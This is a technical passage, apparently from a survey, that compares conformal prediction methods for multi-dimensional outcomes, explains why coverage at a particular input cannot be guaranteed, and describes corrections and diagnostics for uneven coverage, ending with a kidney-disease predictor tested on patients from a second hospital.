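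At the 90% level, PCP covered 90% of drop-offs with regions averaging 0.0089 in area, and HD-PCP covered 89% with regions averaging 0.0064. If the unit is square degrees, these areas are about 83 and 60 square kilometres. The regions picked out downtown Manhattan and the two airports, LaGuardia and JFK. Methods that predict latitude and longitude separately produced boxes, and the method with the smallest boxes averaged 0.0202, more than twice the area of PCP's regions.

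PCP's regions were not clearly smaller than those of CD-split, which thresholds the density directly, although Wang and colleagues describe them as much smaller. CD-split covered 91% with an average region size of 0.0097 and a standard error of 0.0023, so the difference could easily be due to chance. PCP's advantage is that it does about as well without using the density.

### Resetting the radius in a flow's latent space

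A normalizing flow offers another way to handle several dimensions. It maps a point $z$ in its latent space to an outcome $y=t(z,x)$. Since $z$ has a standard normal distribution, a ball around the origin is a natural 90% region. The flow maps this ball to a region of outcomes that holds 90% of the model's probability.

Fang, Tan and Huang (2025) point out in *CONTRA* that the actual coverage of this region can vary greatly with the quality of the flow. Running the flow backwards maps each real outcome $y$ to a latent point $\hat z=t^{-1}(y,x)$, and the region covers the outcome exactly when $\hat z$ is inside the ball. If the flow is right, the latent points follow a standard normal distribution and 90% of them are inside. If the flow's distributions are too narrow, the latent points lie too far out and fewer than 90% are inside.

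Suppose that the true distribution is normal and the flow's width is 20% too small in every direction. The latent points then have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1. The shortfall in coverage grows quickly with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions of the outcome | Radius of the uncorrected 90% ball | Its coverage | Radius that covers 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 81% | 2.06 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 77% | 2.68 |
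| 4 | 2.79 | 71% | 3.49 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 58% | 5.00 |

CONTRA computes the latent points of the $m$ calibration outcomes, sorts their distances from the origin and takes the $k$-th smallest as the new radius. The region for a new input is the image of the resized ball, and it has the usual marginal guarantee. When the outcome is a single number, the distance $|\hat z|$ ranks outcomes in the same order as the PIT-based score $|2F-1|$, so CONTRA extends that score to several dimensions.

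The evidence so far is mixed on how accurate uncorrected flows are in practice. The flow in the laser-plasma study had close to nominal coverage, while flows for several scientific simulators were overconfident. Fang and colleagues report coverage only after calibration, but one of their tables puts an upper limit on what it was before. For several flows, they mapped 1,125 two-dimensional calibration outcomes to latent points and counted those with a coordinate beyond ±7.5. If the flow were exact, fewer than one point in a trillion would be that far out. For flows trained on 3,375 points, the share was 0.71% on one simulated dataset and 1.24% on another.

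On the first dataset, they also subtracted another model's prediction from each outcome and trained flows on the 1,350 remaining training points. The share of far-out points was then between 1.69% and 3.38%. In the worst case, an uncorrected 99% region, whose radius is 3.03, covered at most 96.6% of those outcomes. We can conclude little about a 90% region from the far-out points, since they make up at most about a third of the misses it allows.

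The table below shows results at the 90% level, averaged over 20 random splits. PCP used the same flow as CONTRA, and its coverage was within about one percentage point of CONTRA's. The last column shows the smallest region from methods limited to intervals, boxes or ellipses.

| Dataset | Dimensions | CONTRA's coverage | CONTRA's size | PCP's size | Best simple shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 1 | 90% | 13.23 | 12.54 | 12.55 |
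| Taxi drop-offs | 2 | 89% | 0.00871 | 0.00895 | 0.01077 |
| Building energy | 2 | 87% | 18.24 | 16.40 | 19.14 |
| Supply-chain prices | 2 | 89% | 63,000 | 69,700 | 65,200 |
| River flow, two sites | 2 | 91% | 5.29 | 7.19 | 11.92 |
| River flow, four sites | 4 | 90% | 59 | 113 | 1,092 |
| Simulated ring | 2 | 90% | 300 | 197 | 517 |

CONTRA does best on river flow. For four sites, the ratio of 1,092 to 59 corresponds to a region only about twice as wide in each direction. On the ring, CONTRA's region is 50% larger than PCP's. A flow stretches and bends the ball without tearing it, so the region is always in one piece and has no holes. It therefore has to include the empty middle of the ring, and a region around two separate clusters includes a bridge between them. Fang and colleagues regard a connected region with a smooth boundary as easier to interpret, which is true if the outcomes form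 one cluster.

The test set may explain the 87% coverage on the energy data, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the small training and calibration sets. Differences between calibration sets should mostly average out over 20 splits, and all eight methods had coverage between 84% and 88%. Fang and colleagues used the same test set throughout their simulated experiments. If they also did so here, its 154 buildings give every method the same chance error, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

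Some of their practical advice would void the guarantee because it uses the calibration data to select the model. They suggest comparing flows by how closely the calibration set's latent points resemble a standard normal distribution, and trying two versions of the method before picking the region that suits best.

### Fitting a small mixture to the samples

PCP gives an isolated sample as large a ball as one in a dense cluster. CP4Gen, from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, first sorts the samples into $G$ groups of nearby points with a standard clustering algorithm, k-means. For each group $g$, it computes the share of samples $w_g$, the mean $\mu_g$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_g$, which describes the group's width in each direction and its tilt. The score is

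$$s(x,y)=-\ln\max_{g}\,w_g\,\mathcal N\big(y;\,\mu_g,\,\Sigma_g+\beta^2 I\big),$$

where $\beta^2 I$ is a small constant that prevents a group with a single sample from having zero width. Calibration sets the cut-off as usual, and the reported set is a union of at most $G$ ellipsoids, one per group. A group with very few samples may have a peak below the cut-off, in which case its ellipsoid disappears from the set. If every sample is its own group, the ellipsoids become equal balls and CP4Gen is the same as PCP.

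This amounts to building a small mixture density from the samples and using the negative density as the score. Like that score, it therefore tends to undercover where outcomes vary most.

Yang and colleagues choose $G$ to make the sets small, and they do this on the training data, so the guarantee holds. They tested CP4Gen with a flow-matching model, which is related to diffusion models and learns to turn random noise into a plausible outcome step by step. They drew 30 samples per input and used a nominal level of 90%.

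| Dataset | Dimensions | Coverage, PCP | Coverage, CP4Gen | Size, PCP | Size, CP4Gen | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 1 | 90% | 90% | 147 | 121 | 1 |
| Facebook comments | 1 | 91% | 91% | 12.9 | 10.2 | 1 |
| Medical spending (MEPS 21) | 1 | 91% | 91% | 32.0 | 31.2 | 1 |
| Protein structure | 1 | 90% | 90% | 9.62 | 8.94 | 2 |
| Taxi drop-offs | 2 | 90% | 90% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 30 |
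| Building energy | 2 | 95% | 94% | 23.3 | 21.8 | 1 |
| Rain, two hemispheres | 2 | 85% | 84% | 0.0082 | 0.0072 | 1 |
| Rain, Miami and Key West | 2 | 91% | 91% | 5.83 | 5.42 | 1 |

On ten of the eleven public datasets, CP4Gen's sets were between 3% and 21% smaller than PCP's. On the other, taxi drop-offs, the two methods tied. The best choice was a single group, meaning one bell curve per input, on nine of the eleven datasets, but all 30 groups on taxi drop-offs. For an exactly normal outcome, the calculation above implies a 16% reduction in size, so much of the gain probably comes from avoiding PCP's holes and stray pieces. Yang and colleagues also prove that if the outcome is normal and the model is exact, CP4Gen's set gets sharper as the number of samples grows, whereas PCP's doesn't.

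The rainfall rows come from a model that imitates a climate simulation. Yang and colleagues say that CP4Gen's advantage grows when the outcomes are strongly correlated, as they are in Miami and Key West. Their evidence is a single example in which the region was 14% smaller for the two cities, against 6% for the two hemispheres. In the table's averages, however, the reduction is smaller for the cities (7%) than for the hemispheres (12%).

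The coverage of 84% to 85% for the hemispheres is a more serious problem. The calibration data were simulated years from 1950 to 2014, and the test data were simulated years from 2015 to 2100. Warmer years are not exchangeable with cooler ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large across 50 simulation runs of 86 test years each. Coverage for the two cities was still 91%, so a shift in the data doesn't reduce coverage equally for every outcome.

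### Nine methods on the same models

Comparing set sizes across papers is difficult because each paper trains its own models. Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, ran nine calibration methods on the same fitted models. They used 13 datasets with 7,207 to 50,000 rows and 2 to 16 outcomes. Each dataset had 2,048 calibration points, and the nominal level was 80%. The main model was a normalizing flow, and they repeated the study with a random forest and a ten-component MDN.

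Marginal coverage was accurate for eight of the nine methods. These eight follow the standard split conformal procedure, so the coverage from one calibration set has the Beta distribution described earlier, even when the score involves random samples. With 2,048 calibration points, its standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points. The exception, CopulaCPTS, divides the calibration data in two and uses one half to model how the errors in different outcomes depend on each other. Dheur and colleagues say that it attains marginal coverage but varies more. But on one supply-chain dataset with 16 outcomes, its average coverage over ten runs was 73%, with a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too far below the 80% target to be ordinary variation between runs.

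The region sizes differed much more. The table shows their median and mean for taxi drop-offs and for the 16 supply-chain outcomes. C-PCP replaces PCP's distance with its rank among the distances of fresh samples at the same input, so the radius adapts to the input. L-CP and CONTRA are the same method, which two groups developed at around the same time.

| Method | Taxi, median | Taxi, mean | Supply chain, median | Supply chain, mean |
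|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative density | 2.62 | 2.67 | 0.87 | 78 |
| HPD-split, estimated from samples | 2.62 | 3.21 | 0.24 | 270 million |
| PCP | 4.03 | 4.55 | 0.70 | 57 |
| HD-PCP | 3.18 | 3.54 | 0.68 | 43 |
| C-PCP | 4.02 | 5.36 | 0.22 | 150 million |
| L-CP | 4.94 | 6.51 | 0.20 | 150 million |
| Boxes from quantile regression | 4.26 | 5.68 | 0.53 | 240,000 |

The mean volumes are huge because the regions have 16 dimensions, and doubling a region's width in each one multiplies its volume by 65,536. L-CP's mean volume is 150 million and its median is 0.20, but a region with the mean volume is only 3.6 times as wide in each direction as one with the median volume, so a few uncertain inputs can produce such a large mean. Methods that adapt to the input produce small regions for typical inputs and very large ones for uncertain inputs. A fixed cut-off or radius limits the size of every region,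 which lowers coverage for uncertain inputs.

Across all 13 datasets, HPD-split had the smallest median size of the methods that adapt to the input, and the negative density had the smallest mean. PCP's median sizes tended to be the largest. L-CP's median region for taxi drop-offs was 23% larger than PCP's, but CONTRA's average region was 3% smaller than PCP's on the same task. The two papers used different flows and numbers of trips, so neither result shows which method generally gives smaller regions.

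Methods that draw samples for every case typically took 100 to 200 times as long to calibrate and test as L-CP or the negative density. The extra time may be unavoidable for a diffusion model, since L-CP needs an invertible model and the negative density needs a model that provides a density.

Dheur and colleagues also tried eight of the methods on small colour images, each made of 3,072 numbers, using a flow that generates an image from its label. At a nominal level of 90%, with 1,500 calibration images, all eight had coverage between 89.8% and 90.3%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the size of the regions does. The mean volume was too large for the computer to represent, so they compared logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, PCP's typical region had the same volume as one about 1.5 times as wide as HPD-split's in each dimension. Nobody can list or picture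 such a region, so its practical use is to test whether a given image belongs to it.

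## Coverage at a particular input

In the earlier example, outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in the steady half of the inputs and 3 in the variable half. If the model predicts only the centre and the conformal score is the outcome's distance from it, a large calibration set gives every input an interval of about ±3.85 around the predicted centre. These intervals cover 90% of all outcomes, but nearly 100% in the steady half and 80% in the variable half. The risk of a miss in the variable half is therefore 20%, twice the stated 10%.

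A density model that has learned the two widths avoids this. With a PIT-based score, its intervals are proportional to its predicted widths, and calibration only sets the multiplier.

| Widths the model predicts | Calibrated intervals | Coverage, steady half | Coverage, variable half | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in both halves | ±3.85 and ±3.85 | 99.99% | 80% | 7.70 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | ±2.40 and ±3.99 | 98% | 82% | 6.39 |
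| 1 and 3 | ±1.64 and ±4.93 | 90% | 90% | 6.58 |

Model quality still matters after calibration, but neither marginal coverage nor average interval length is a reliable measure of it. All three models have the same marginal coverage, and the model that has only partly learned the widths has the shortest intervals on average.

*A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* proves that, for independent draws, split conformal sets have equal coverage at every input, at all levels and calibration sizes, if and only if the score is pivotal, meaning that its distribution doesn't depend on the input. In the example, the distance from the centre is typically three times as large in the variable half, so it isn't pivotal. Dividing it by the true width makes it pivotal.

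The paper also proves that the coverage at an input differs from the marginal coverage by at most the largest gap between the score's cumulative distribution at that input and its cumulative distribution overall. For the constant-length intervals in the example, this gap is 24 percentage points. It occurs at the 64% level, where the intervals cover 88% of the steady half and 40% of the variable half. Coverage can therefore be much more uneven at middle levels than at 90%.

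Another of its bounds involves the training loss. Let $\kappa$ be the amount by which a model's expected negative log-likelihood exceeds the lowest possible value. After calibration with a PIT-based or highest-density score, the root-mean-square gap in coverage across inputs is at most $\sqrt{2\kappa}$. The bound is loose. For the model that predicts 1.5 and 2.5, $\kappa$ is 0.083 and the bound is 41 points, while the largest actual gap at any level is 14. For real data, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so nobody knows $\kappa$. But the bound shows that a good enough density model has nearly even coverage across inputs after calibration.

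### Why no method can promise it

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% marginal coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients are few and the ranges are right for more than 95% of older patients. Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for someone with their own age, history and symptoms.

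Vovk proved in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each input for every possible distribution. If a method has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every input whatever the distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. When inputs are continuous, this includes almost every input.

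A finite dataset can't rule out unexpected outcomes in a small enough region of inputs. Suppose a method uses 10,000 labelled points to guarantee 90% coverage at every input. If a neighbourhood around an input $x$ is so small that only one input in a million falls inside it, there is a 99% probability that none of the 10,000 points does.

Now imagine a second world that is identical except inside the neighbourhood, where outcomes are spread evenly between $-L$ and $L$ for some enormous $L$. The promise applies there too, so in the second world the interval at $x$ must contain at least 90% of that range on average. But 99% of the time the data look the same in both worlds, and the method then reports the same interval in both. In the original world, the expected length is therefore at least

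$$2L\,(0.90-0.01).$$

Since $L$ can be as large as we like, the expected length is infinite.

The theorem is about the average length, so some of the intervals can be short. A method can have exactly 90% coverage at every input and still be useless, for example by reporting the whole number line with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise.

The theorem does not apply to input values that occur repeatedly. If the only input is a patient's blood type, one can calibrate separately for each type. The theorem shows that no method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions, but conditional coverage may still be good on a particular dataset.

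Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to calibrate for marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. For 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the population, the marginal level is 99%. The intervals then miss 1% of all outcomes, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, that group still has 90% coverage. With normal outcomes, these intervals are 57% longer than intervals with 90% marginal coverage. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as 1% of the population requires a marginal level of 99.9%, which makes the intervals twice as long as at 90%.

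Their main theorem shows that no method can guarantee this with intervals that are essentially shorter than the crude ones. The difficulty is that the guarantee must hold for every group, and the groups can be arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients. A modified version of split conformal prediction can achieve the guarantee for a simpler family of groups, such as groups of similar patients, with extra interval length that depends on how complex the family is.

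### Trusting a mixture of experts

The impossibility proof relies on a distribution that changes abruptly in a tiny region of the input space. A model that relates the outcomes at one input to those at other inputs rules out such a change, if the model is right.

Such a model is plausible for phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the ocean. A sample of seawater contains several subpopulations of cells, and within each one the logarithm of cell diameter roughly follows a bell curve. Both the typical diameter and the share of each subpopulation depend on conditions such as temperature and salinity. An oceanographer would want a prediction set that covers 95% of cells at a given temperature and salinity. A set with only marginal coverage might cover too few cells in warm water and too many in cold water.

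For data of this kind, Javanmard, Shao and Bien (2022), in *Prediction Sets for High-Dimensional Mixture of Experts Models*, construct prediction sets without a calibration set. Their model is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\,b_k\cdot x,\,\sigma_k^2\big),\qquad \pi_k(x)=\frac{e^{a_k\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\cdot x}}.$$

This is an MDN with no hidden layers, in which each component has the same width at every input. The method has four steps:

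1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood with a penalty that sets many of the coefficients to zero.
2. Correct each component's predicted centre at $x$, because the penalty biases it.
3. Widen each component by adding the estimated variance of its corrected centre to $\sigma_k^2$.
4. Report the highest-density set of the widened mixture.

The widening serves the same purpose as the $1/n$ term in the t interval for normally distributed data. It accounts for errors in the centres but not for errors in the weights or the widths $\sigma_k$, which the theory treats as negligible in large samples.

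The theorem says that as the sample grows, coverage at a new input approaches at least the nominal level, up to an error that a finer numerical grid makes as small as one likes. This is conditional coverage, which conformal calibration can't guarantee, but it holds only in the limit and under strong assumptions:

- The data really come from a mixture of experts.
- The estimation error, added up over all coefficients, shrinks faster than about $n^{-1/4}$.
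- The inputs have no heavy tails.
- The widths $\sigma_k$ are positive and bounded, and the components' coefficients aren't too far apart.

Javanmard and colleagues don't prove that their fitting procedure meets the condition on estimation error. Other researchers have proved suitable rates for simpler mixtures with two groups, and Javanmard and colleagues conjecture a similar rate here. Under that conjecture, the number of nonzero coefficients must grow more slowly than the fourth root of $n$. The theorem also assumes that separate data determine the correction in step 2, but their experiments use the same data throughout.

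Their simulations support the theory when the model is right. The simplest has two groups, one whose average follows a parabola and one whose average is constant, and the first group's share falls from 90% to 10% across the input range. They fitted the model to 100 points, drew 1,000 new outcomes at each input, and repeated this 500 times. Coverage of the 95% sets was close to 95% across the range, and slightly above it where the two groups were close together.

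A harder simulation had 501 input variables and only 750 measurements, with about 2,000 parameters. Coverage was about 95% at each of 100 new input points, whatever the shares of the two groups. Linear quantile regression without a penalty fails badly with that many parameters. The mixture's sets reach this coverage because the penalty takes advantage of how few coefficients matter, and because the bias correction and widening allow for much of the remaining error.

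On real data, they used 81 properties of a material to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. They trained on 200 materials, chose a two-component mixture using 1,000 others, and tested on about 20,000. To check conditional coverage, they divided the test materials into five groups by the property most correlated with the outcome. The 95% sets covered 94.8% to 97.2% of outcomes, depending on the group. They report 97.1% coverage overall, but the group figures average 96.1%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

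This is encouraging, because a linear mixture of two groups is surely not exactly right for superconductors. But groups based on one property can't reveal undercoverage that depends on other properties, and none of the simulations violated the assumptions.

The example with two noise widths shows how coverage at an input can miss 90% when the theorem's assumptions fail. Suppose the model has only one component, so it must use the same width everywhere. Even with unlimited data, it fits a standard deviation of 2.24, the root mean square of 1 and 3, and its 90% interval is ±3.68. Coverage is almost 100% in the steady half, 78% in the variable half and 89% overall. Conformal calibration would widen the interval to ±3.85, which corrects the average but raises coverage in the variable half by only two percentage points. A second component can fix the problem if the weights $\pi_k(x)$ can separate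 the two halves, but the functional form of those weights is restricted.

### Searching for the worst-covered group

In practice, how much coverage varies across inputs depends on the model and the score. Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, tested calibrated MDNs on 12 datasets with several outcomes each. They held out 2,048 points for calibration and used two scores, the negative log density and PCP's distance to the nearest sample. As expected, marginal coverage was correct.

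They then looked for badly covered groups using worst-slab coverage. A slab contains all the inputs between two parallel planes, so with two input variables it is a straight band across the plot. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in a search over many slab directions and positions, counting only slabs that hold at least 20% of the test points.

At the 90% level, worst-slab coverage was between 72% and 88% for the density score and between 73% and 84% for PCP. Neither score is designed for even coverage, since both use a single cut-off or radius for all inputs, so these results are stronger evidence against the scores than against MDNs. The comparison did not include HPD-split.

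Worst-slab coverage also exaggerates the problem, as Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2026). Even if every input has exactly 90% coverage, some slabs will contain more misses than others by chance, and the procedure picks the worst one. In the paper's simulation, the spread of the outcome depended on one of eight input variables. With 1,500 test points, prediction sets with exactly 90% coverage at every input had a worst-slab coverage of 79%, while sets of constant length, whose coverage did vary with the input, had 74%.

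This bias is probably smaller in Plassier and colleagues' results, because the same measure was usually between 84% and 90% after their correction. The shortfalls of 10 to 15 points before the correction are therefore mostly real.

Braun and colleagues propose a more reliable test, which turns the question into a prediction task:

1. Label each test point $z=1$ if its outcome is inside the reported set and $z=0$ if it isn't.
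2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $h(x)$ that $z=1$ from the input alone, using cross-validation so that no point is scored by a classifier trained on it.
3. Compute

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}\big(h(x_i)-(1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(z_i-(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of test points.

If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting 90%, and the average is zero apart from random variation. If coverage varies and the classifier always correctly identifies whether it is above or below 90%, the expected result is the average distance between the coverage at an input and 90%, which is 10 points for the constant ±3.85 intervals. A classifier that gets some inputs wrong gives a lower result, so the method tends to underestimate unevenness, and a result near zero doesn't prove that coverage is even.

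In the simulation with eight inputs, the true average distance was 9.8 points for the constant-length sets. The new test estimated 9.1 points for those sets and −0.5 for the perfect ones. A common alternative, clustering the inputs and measuring coverage in each cluster, gave 1.6 and 1.4 points respectively. Its two estimates were nearly the same because clusters formed from all eight inputs mix steady and variable cases.

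They also compared conformal methods on 12 datasets at the 90% level, repeating each experiment ten times. The table shows the estimated average distance of coverage from 90%, in percentage points, for the six datasets with a single outcome. C-PCP is the version of PCP that ranks each distance among those of fresh samples. The method in the last column scores an outcome by its distance from the predicted centre divided by the predicted width.

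| Dataset | Constant length | Negative density | HPD-split | C-PCP | Distance over width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailerons | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Bank | 9.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Computer activity | 9.6 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Houses | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Miami homes | 8.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Sulfur | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

HPD-split would have perfectly even coverage if its density were right. Here its coverage was clearly more even than that of the negative density on only one dataset, and its sets were 7% to 51% larger. The estimated densities must have been wrong in ways that differed between inputs. The simplest adaptive score, which needs only a centre and a width, had the most even coverage of the five on four datasets. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the model behind it, but it suggests that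 a well-estimated width can help more than a flexible density.

Braun and colleagues conclude that more even coverage often requires larger sets.

### Correcting the score with a learned quantile

Plassier and colleagues' remedy, rectified conformal prediction, works with any score. It estimates how large the score usually gets at each input and judges each outcome relative to that. For a calibrated MDN, the procedure is:

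1. Train the MDN, freeze it and choose a score $s(x,y)$, such as the negative log density.
2. Split the calibration set at random into two parts.
3. On the first part, compute the scores and train a small network with the pinball loss to predict their $1-\alpha$ quantile at each input. Call the prediction $\hat q(x)$.
4. On the second part, compute the rectified scores $s(x,y)-\hat q(x)$.
5. Take the cut-off $c$ from these $m'$ rectified scores, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
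6. For a new input, report every outcome with $s(x,y)\le\hat q(x)+c$.

In the example with two widths, let the score be the distance from the centre. Its true 90% quantile is 1.64 in the steady half and 4.93 in the variable half. Suppose the small network predicts 1.8 and 4.5, each about 9% off. The cut-off $c$ is then about 0.02, and the intervals are ±1.82 and ±4.52. They cover 93% of the steady half and 87% of the variable half, which is much more even than 100% and 80%. If $\hat q$ were exact, $c$ would be close to zero and both halves would have 90% coverage.

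The procedure keeps the finite-sample guarantee of marginal coverage, however bad $\hat q$ is, because step 5 uses only data that neither network has seen. It does not guarantee coverage at a particular input. Plassier and colleagues prove that coverage at an input is close to 90% plus the error of $\hat q$ there, measured as a difference in coverage. The approximation error depends on the average error of $\hat q$ and on a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m'}$. In a simulation, they replaced more and more of $\hat q$ with random noise. Coverage among the worst-covered tenth of inputs fell from 90% to 84%, 75% and finally 59%, while marginal coverage stayed correct.

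The table shows worst-slab coverage at the 90% level before and after rectification on five of the 12 datasets.

| Dataset | Negative density | Rectified | PCP | Rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 72% | 86% | 73% | 83% |
| Medical spending (MEPS 20) | 72% | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| Blog posts | 75% | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Taxi drop-offs | 85% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Supply-chain prices (scm20d) | 88% | 88% | 83% | 89% |

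Like sets from other methods that adapt to the input, rectified sets are larger on average but usually smaller for a typical input. On another round of the medical survey, the median region size for the density score fell from 0.43 to 0.23, while the mean rose from 0.75 to 6.07. River flow was an exception, as its median region became about four times as wide in each of eight dimensions.

Splitting the calibration set leaves fewer points for each task. An alternative is to train ten extra models, each on nine tenths of the training data, and learn $\hat q$ from their scores on the held-out tenths. This improved worst-slab coverage on most datasets, but took from about two minutes to an hour per dataset, while the ordinary version took less than five seconds.

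The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès has a stronger guarantee, which covers a family of groups or shifts that the user chooses in advance. It did about as well as rectification on worst-slab coverage, but it solves an optimisation problem for every new input and was between 200 and 100,000 times slower. It found no solution on two of the datasets.

### Modelling the whole distribution of the score

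Rectification learns one quantile of the score, so a different coverage level needs a new network. The paper on pivotal scores models the score's whole distribution at each input instead. Let $\hat F(s\mid x)$ be the estimated cumulative distribution of the score. The corrected score is

$$\hat s(x,y)=\hat F\big(s(x,y)\mid x\big),$$

which is the PIT applied to the score instead of the outcome. If $\hat F$ is right and the score is continuous, the corrected score is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input and is therefore pivotal. HPD-split is a special case, with the negative density as the original score.

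The score is a single number even if the outcome has many dimensions, so a one-dimensional MDN or flow is enough to model it. Conformal calibration on separate data then gives the usual marginal coverage guarantee. The correction changes the size of the prediction set at each input but not its shape, so box-shaped sets remain boxes.

In a simulation with one input and noise that varied more than tenfold, a flow trained on 5,000 scores reduced the average coverage gap to about a seventh of its uncorrected size. A five-component MDN reduced it less. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 scores.

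The main test used 44,484 recordings of a robot arm. A pretrained model for tabular data predicted the torques at seven joints from 21 measurements of position, speed and acceleration, and the score was the largest scaled error among the joints. The measure of unevenness was the difference between the highest and lowest coverage across ten clusters of test inputs.

| Method | Gap at the 60% level | Gap at the 90% level | Median volume at the 90% level |
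|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53 points | 25 points | 391 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 27 points | 12 points | 15,989 |
| HPD-split | 10 points | 6 points | 504 |
| CONTRA | 10 points | 6 points | 515 |
| Corrected score | 9 points | 6 points | 89 |

The uncorrected gap is about twice as large at the 60% level as at the 90% level, as the example with two widths would suggest. Some of the remaining gap is due to chance. With about 740 test points per cluster, a method with exactly 90% coverage everywhere would typically show a gap of three or four points, so the gaps for the three best methods are close to the smallest this test could detect.

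The corrected score produced much smaller regions than HPD-split and CONTRA, but it started from the pretrained model's accurate predictions, while the other two used a flow trained from scratch without tuning. According to the paper, tuning could make HPD-split and CONTRA more efficient.

The recordings also form a time series, which was shuffled before splitting. Most test points therefore probably have near-identical neighbours in the data used for training and calibration. This makes the score's distribution at each input easier to estimate than it would be for a movement the arm had never made.

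## A kidney disease predictor moved to other patients

Nearly all the coverage results so far use test cases from the same source as the calibration data. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, calibrated five predictors of chronic kidney disease (CKD) on patients from one hospital and applied them to patients from another.

The five predictors are classifiers, so they return probabilities for "disease" and "no disease" instead of a density over numbers. Split conformal prediction gives them the same guarantee, because the rank argument uses only the scores. The score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the patient's true label, so it is larger for less likely outcomes, as the negative density is. (Eniolade's text has "the most likely class" instead of the true label, probably by mistake, since such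 a score would ignore the outcome.) The reported set contains every label with a small enough score, so it can hold one label, both or neither.

### Coverage in two hospitals

The main dataset has 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 250 of them with kidney disease, and 24 inputs per patient. Eniolade trained on 279 patients, calibrated on 60 at the 90% level and tested on 61. The second cohort has 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of them with the disease. The Boston records lacked seven of the inputs, so for each of those Eniolade gave every Boston patient the typical value from the Indian training data. The Boston records are a small public demonstration set, and Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a formal validation.

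| Classifier | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients given one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 97% | 23% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% |

Labelling every Boston patient "no disease" would have covered 76%. Logistic regression was right for 23 of the 97, exactly the number with the disease, as it would have been if it had labelled everyone diseased. A conformal set containing both labels indicates doubt, but the average set sizes imply that no classifier produced one for any Boston patient, and that each set had one label or none.

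### Was the 80% a failure of the method?

Eniolade attributes logistic regression's 80% coverage in Vellore to its poor probabilities. But the guarantee holds for poor models too. Poor probabilities cause more patients to get both labels without lowering average coverage.

Chance is a more likely explanation. With only 60 calibration patients, coverage can easily be several points off, and a test set of 61 adds more noise. With both sources of error, coverage under a fair random split is 49 or fewer of the 61 test patients, as happened here, about 6% of the time. With five classifiers, the probability that at least one does this badly is between 6% and 30%, depending on how much their errors coincide.

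A split that was not exchangeable could also lower coverage, but Eniolade's procedure shows no sign of one. The split was random, with nearly the same share of diseased patients in each part, and the tuning used only the training patients. The other four classifiers had coverage of 92% to 98% on the same patients. Repeating the split many times would help settle the question, because average coverage should be about 90%.

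The poor probabilities do explain which patients the sets missed. Logistic regression correctly classified all 38 diseased test patients but only 9 of the 23 healthy ones. Together with the set sizes, this implies that all 12 misses were healthy patients whose set contained only "disease". Coverage was therefore 100% for diseased patients and 48% for healthy ones, an imbalance that a marginal guarantee allows.

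### Where the rank argument breaks

If new scores follow a different distribution from the calibration scores, a new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them. Let $G$ be the cumulative distribution of scores in the calibration population and $G'$ the one in the new population. With a large calibration set, the cut-off $q$ satisfies $G(q)=1-\alpha$, but its coverage on new cases is $G'(q)$. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between these two values to measure the error in marginal coverage. Collecting more calibration data from the old population doesn't help, because those data contain no information about $G'$.

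For example, suppose a density model predicts normal distributions that are exactly right for the calibration population. Calibration then leaves its 90% intervals unchanged, so coverage in a new population is the same with or without calibration. If the errors in the new population are twice as large, the intervals cover 59% of outcomes. If the spread is the same but the predicted centre is off by one standard deviation, they cover 74%.

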